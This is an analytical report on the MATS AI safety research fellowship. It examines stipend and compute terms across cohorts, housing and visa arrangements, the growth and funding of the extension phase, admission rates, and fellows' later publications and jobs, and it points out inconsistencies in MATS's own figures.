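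In the Winter 2023–24 survey, fellows rated themselves on ten-point scales at the start and the end. Their average ratings rose by 1.5 points for technical skill, 1.9 for knowledge of the field's research agendas, 1.4 for research taste and 1.3 for constructing theories of change. Some fellows' ratings fell, perhaps because they had discovered how much they did not know. Asking twice is better than asking people at the end how much they have improved, but there was no comparison group, and people who spend ten weeks on research elsewhere probably improve too.

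### Stipends and compute

In Summer 2023, fellows received $40 an hour from AI Safety Support, a separate organisation that made the grants. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend they would have accepted. The average answer was $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour, and 35% would have taken part unpaid. Excluding them, the average was $21.79 an hour. MATS and AI Safety Support settled on $30 an hour for Winter 2023–24, which would have satisfied 85% of the alumni.

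The survey covered only people who had accepted a place, so it missed anyone who had stayed away because the stipend was too low. MATS acknowledged this survivorship bias, and also that alumni knew how valuable the fellowship had been to them, which applicants do not. It argued that these problems would exist at any stipend level. That is true, but it means the survey cannot show how many good applicants a cut would deter, although MATS had heard of one such case.

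However, MATS estimated that the cut paid for about 18 extra places in a cohort of 63. The savings on stipends alone roughly account for this. Saving $10 an hour on 63 fellows for 400 hours each comes to $252,000, or nearly 16 stipends at the old rate. Adding the savings on the 24 people MATS paid during Neel Nanda's training brings the total to about 18. But this leaves no money for the extra fellows' housing and meals, so the real number was probably somewhat lower. Even a dozen more places would be a large gain, because MATS was turning away people its mentors wanted.

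The table shows how the terms have changed. The hourly rates assume a 40-hour week, and the Summer 2023 total is calculated from the hourly rate.

| Cohort | Research phase | Stipend | Hourly rate | Advertised compute budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 8 weeks | $12,800 | $40 | No fixed sum |
| Winter 2023–24 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | $30 | No fixed sum |
| Summer 2025 | 10 weeks | $12,000 | $30 | No fixed sum |
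| Summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $31.25 | $12,000 |
| Autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $12,500 | $31.25 | $20,000 |
| Winter 2027 | 12 weeks | $19,200 | $40 | $24,000 |

The Winter 2027 stipend of $19,200 for 480 hours works out to $40 an hour. This restores the Summer 2023 rate in dollars, but the money buys less because prices have risen since then. MATS advertises the same stipend and compute budget for Summer 2027.

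The compute budget pays for experiments on AI models. For Winter 2027, MATS advertises $24,000 on its website, but its announcement gives caps of $8,000 a month for non-technical streams and $16,000 for technical ones. Over three months these come to $24,000 and $48,000, so a technical fellow could receive twice the advertised figure. That figure probably follows the formula from the previous cohort, Autumn 2026, when MATS offered $8,000 a month. A notice on the listings site Opportunity Desk (2026) gave the total for that cohort as $20,000, which is two and a half months at that rate. The technical cap for Winter 2027 is four times the monthly budget for Summer 2026, although it is a maximum and not a guaranteed sum.

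### Housing, offices and visas

MATS also provides a private room and catered meals, and pays for travel to and from the program. Alumni gave these benefits among their reasons for being willing to accept a low stipend. In Winter 2023–24, fellows lived and worked at Lighthaven, a renovated inn in Berkeley. Staff worried that fellows would find it hard to stop working, but of the 56 who answered, 44 said the balance felt right, 8 said they had worked too much and 4 said too little. One mentor disliked having to meet fellows on a couch in a public area. Fellows now work from offices in Berkeley or London, depending partly on their mentor's preference, and MATS allows some to work remotely.

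About half of all fellows come from outside the United States. Until at least Summer 2025, they entered on B-1 business visas or under the visa waiver program, which allows citizens of some countries to stay for up to 90 days. A 12-week research phase would use 84 of those days. MATS now arranges and pays for J-1 exchange visas instead. Fellows who need one cannot participate part-time in the United States. Those who have trouble getting a US visa can usually work from London, but only if they already have the right to work there or can arrange it themselves, because MATS does not help with British visas.

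## The extension phase

Eight to twelve weeks is rarely enough to turn a research idea into a published paper. In 2024, almost all the fellows who extended told MATS they wanted to continue research that had just started to go well but was far from publishable. The extension gives them time to finish their experiments and write them up. Publications also matter for getting a job. By the end of Summer 2023, fellows named their publication record more often than anything else as an obstacle to a career in alignment. According to Nanda, fellows often extend for 3 to 12 months to finish a paper, and some publish a second one.

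During the extension, MATS holds fewer events, and mentors usually meet fellows less often. MATS expects fellows to run their own projects and to plan what they will do afterwards.

### From two months to a year

The extension grew from a possible two months in early 2023 to about four months for the next two cohorts. *Apply to MATS 7.0* (2024) advertised four months again in September 2024, and by March 2025 *Apply to MATS 8.0* (2025) offered 6 to 12 months. MATS now grants six months by default, and fellows can apply later for another six. A fellow who gets both spends more than four times as long in the extension as in a 12-week research phase.

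### Why so many fellows went to London

London became an option soon after the first full cohort finished in Berkeley. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) describes a $457,380 grant to Conjecture, an AI safety company, for office space and operations support. The grant paid for a London extension for a cohort that had started in Berkeley, presumably the Summer 2022 cohort. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) then added $245,000 for the third cohort. From 2023, fellows in London worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared AI safety office.

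Immigration rules gave many fellows a strong reason to move to London for the extension. The ten-week research phase used up most of the 90 days that the US visa waiver program allows. A B-1 visa allowed up to 180 days, but a fellow who arrived on January 8, 2024, when the winter research phase began, would have reached that limit in early July, before the extension ended. Britain allowed visits of up to six months for independent research, long enough for the whole extension. London also had the largest AI safety community outside the San Francisco Bay Area, and some mentors lived in nearby time zones.

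In 2024, about 45% of fellows worked in London, about 45% worked remotely, and 11% worked in Berkeley. Most remote fellows cited visas or personal reasons. Among those who signed up for LISA, 58% worked there regularly and 17% rarely or never did.

London's advantage has probably narrowed since then, because MATS now arranges J-1 visas for the United States and a fellow who extends for a full year would stay longer than a six-month British visit allows. According to its *Frequently asked questions*, MATS now encourages fellows to work from Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., and allows remote work if the mentor endorses it.

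### Admission and funding

In 2023 and 2024, fellows needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and usually a grant from outside MATS to enter the extension phase. Most grants came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS also treated a grant as evidence of quality, because a funder with no stake in the cohort had judged the research. Fellows who needed a grant had to look for money during an already short research phase.

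The advertised requirements for the extension changed between September 2024 and March 2025. *Apply to MATS 7.0* listed a mentor's endorsement and external funding as the main requirements. *Apply to MATS 8.0* replaced the funding requirement with a double-blind review of the research plan, in which reviewers and fellows don't know each other's identities. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) describes a grant of $709,567, awarded in October 2024, for up to ten mentors and fellows to continue their research. This grant may have been a step towards dropping the funding requirement. *Apply to MATS 8.0* did not specify who would pay for everyone else, but by January 2026 MATS was advertising the extension as fully funded.

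An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives dates for Winter 2026 but still describes an extension of 4 to 6 months and tells fellows to find their own funding. It also contains dates for Summer 2025, so MATS probably updated only part of an old text.

For Autumn 2026, MATS arranges $7,680 a month for stipend and housing together and $8,000 a month for compute, or $46,080 and $48,000 over six months. The stipend is less generous than it looks because it has to cover rent, whereas MATS provides a room separately during the research phase. A Winter 2027 fellow will receive $6,400 a month and a free room in the research phase. If the extension terms stay the same, that fellow will then have only $1,280 a month more for rent, and many fellows will be worse off.

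Even so, six months of stipends for 75 fellows cost MATS about $3.5 million, more than half the cash donations it listed for 2024. MATS probably could not have offered this to so many people before its income grew.

MATS reports that about 80% of those who apply for the extension get in, and that about 75% of all fellows continue. It confused the two figures when it announced Autumn 2026, writing that over 80% "of fellows" receive an extension. The table lists them separately. Its Summer 2025 row combines the number of fellows continuing, from *Apply to MATS 9.0*, with the cohort size, which Michala and colleagues also reported.

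| Cohort | Share of fellows who applied | Share of applicants accepted | Share of all fellows who continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 55% | 76% | 42% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 79% (50 of 63) | 72% (36 of 50) | 57% (36 of 63) |
| Summer 2025 | About 96%, if MATS accepted 80% | About 80% in "recent cohorts" | 77% (75 of 98) |

The share of fellows who continue into the extension phase has nearly doubled, mainly because more of them apply. MATS has become only slightly more lenient with applicants. Arranged funding is a likely reason for the latest rise, although applications had already increased sharply when fellows still needed outside grants.

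There is little evidence that the blind review picks out the fellows who will do best. Research-plan scores barely correlate with mentors' ratings or with later publication. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, whose title abbreviates two names for the plan, reports that in three cohorts the correlation between a fellow's score and whether they later published was between −0.03 and 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If high scores helped fellows get an extension, and so more time to publish, the true predictive value could be even lower. The most recent cohort had had little time to publish, but the correlations were no higher in the two earlier ones. The review may still be useful as a check on mentors who endorse everyone.

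### How the 2024 fellows fared

MATS studied one extension closely, which ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. All 36 fellows worked full-time, and nobody left early. Near the end, 16 of them, mostly in London, answered a survey about their plans. Eighteen, half the group, took part in a follow-up about five months after the extension. Those who were doing well may have been more willing to reply.

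About 75% of the cohort had published their research in some form, whether as a paper, a blog post or code. MATS also gave a figure of 57% for peer-reviewed papers, but its summary and main text disagree about what this is a percentage of. In the summary, it is the share of published fellows whose work a conference had accepted, which would be about 43% of the cohort, while in the main text it is the share of the whole cohort. Even 43% is a good result, since MATS expects most fellows to write their first paper during the extension.

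Of the 18 people in the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some related work. Six were independent researchers, four were pursuing doctorates and three had no job. One had co-founded a safety organisation, Decode Research, and one was building skills in industry outside AI safety.

The study also gives inconsistent figures for how many had joined existing organisations. MATS first reported that 6% (one person) worked at a technical safety organisation, and later that about 17% (three people) had found work at "established orgs". The higher figure is probably the right count of people with such jobs, because it makes the categories add up to exactly 18 people. But those three may not all have worked on safety, since one fellow had joined a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models, in a technical role outside safety.

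Few fellows got the job they had hoped for, though MATS could compare plans with later jobs for only a small number of people. In the exit survey, almost all fellows gave an existing safety organisation as their first or second choice. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab and did so. Several had tried, and at least one of them was unemployed. Plans that depended less on an employer worked out better. Two people entered or continued a doctorate as planned, and one who had planned to start an organisation founded Decode Research.

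Most fellows had expected the difficulty. At least 60% of exit survey respondents worried about their technical readiness, and some mentioned that leading labs asked for three to five years of engineering experience, which four months of research cannot provide. Others worried about visas, or about depending on grants if they became independent researchers, as a third of those in the follow-up did.

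MATS called the three cases of unemployment a partial failure of its process for preparing fellows to leave. It blamed a lack of backup plans, the difficulty of moving from supervised research into industry, and gaps in skills and experience. It also acknowledged that the field had fewer jobs than people who wanted them. Three cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and even if the 18 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be between 4% and 41%.

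### Independence and isolation

Fellows liked having more freedom and fewer commitments during the extension. They described the research phase as a time for exploring ideas and the extension as a time for carrying them out. One thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because she could explore on her own and work with people from other streams. About a third of fellows fell short of their goals, about a third met them and about a third exceeded them.

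Some fellows felt isolated or struggled with motivation. Mentors were often much less involved than before, and former fellows advised newcomers to agree with their mentors on how much help to expect and to plan for a mentor's absence. Fellows in London had weekly lightning talks, outside speakers and a visit to Google DeepMind, where they could pitch their projects to researchers. Remote fellows had fewer chances to meet people.

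Fellows found research managers more helpful in the extension phase than in the research phase, largely because mentors were around less. However, less experienced fellows were often unsure how to use a manager, and some wanted managers to take more initiative. In one case, new fellows were extending an earlier fellow's research without knowing about that person. MATS thought an early introduction could have saved them several weeks.

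MATS proposed three main remedies. Regular career coaching would help fellows make backup plans, and staff would find out early which fellows had visa problems or skill gaps. More research management would help with papers and project planning. MATS also wanted to try some light structure, such as opening and closing events, regular progress sharing and optional milestones tied to conference deadlines. In 2024, papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, were due on May 22, seven weeks after the extension began, so a fellow who had not planned for the deadline could easily miss it.

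These proposals fit the complaints about isolation and drift, and the milestones could help without taking away much freedom. Coaching seems less likely to solve the employment problem. It can help someone choose a more realistic plan, but it cannot give them years of engineering experience or create more jobs.

### Changes and results since 2024

MATS has since adopted much of the structure it proposed. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* (2026), a job advertisement, describes an extension with milestones, kickoff events, workshops, seminars and professional-development sessions. It also mentions a handbook for fellows, a separate head of the extension and two new posts. The new managers will run onboarding and offboarding, help research managers hand over fellows from one phase to the next, and track what fellows do afterwards. Recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 fellows, about twice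 as many as in 2024, so MATS probably needed some of these changes just to support the larger cohorts. The advertisement lists coaching and job placement only as an area in which a new manager might specialise, so it is less clear whether every fellow now gets regular career coaching.

According to the same advertisement, fellows typically finish with at least one publication at a major machine learning conference and their next career step secured, including safety jobs at frontier AI companies. These claimed outcomes are much better than the 2024 results, but MATS gave no figures to support them. According to MATS's *Summer 2026*, fellows in the Anthropic-led megastream often end up at Anthropic, Redwood Research or OpenAI. That stream may be unusual, because researchers at those organisations supervise its projects and see firsthand how well the fellows work.

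MATS reports that, among alumni who chose to answer the 2025 survey, 10 of 12 who extended after Summer 2024 had published something, compared with 7 of 11 from that cohort who did not extend. For Winter 2024–25, the figures were 15 of 20 and 7 of 10, and 30% of each group had a paper at a top conference. These differences are small, and MATS selected the fellows who extended, so the figures are weak evidence of what the extra months achieved.

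The survey's employment figures are not reliable enough to settle the matter. They list all 18 respondents from the Summer 2025 extension as working at a frontier lab, although that extension had only just begun. MATS reports that 75% of all alumni who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, but it does not publish a separate figure for those who extended.
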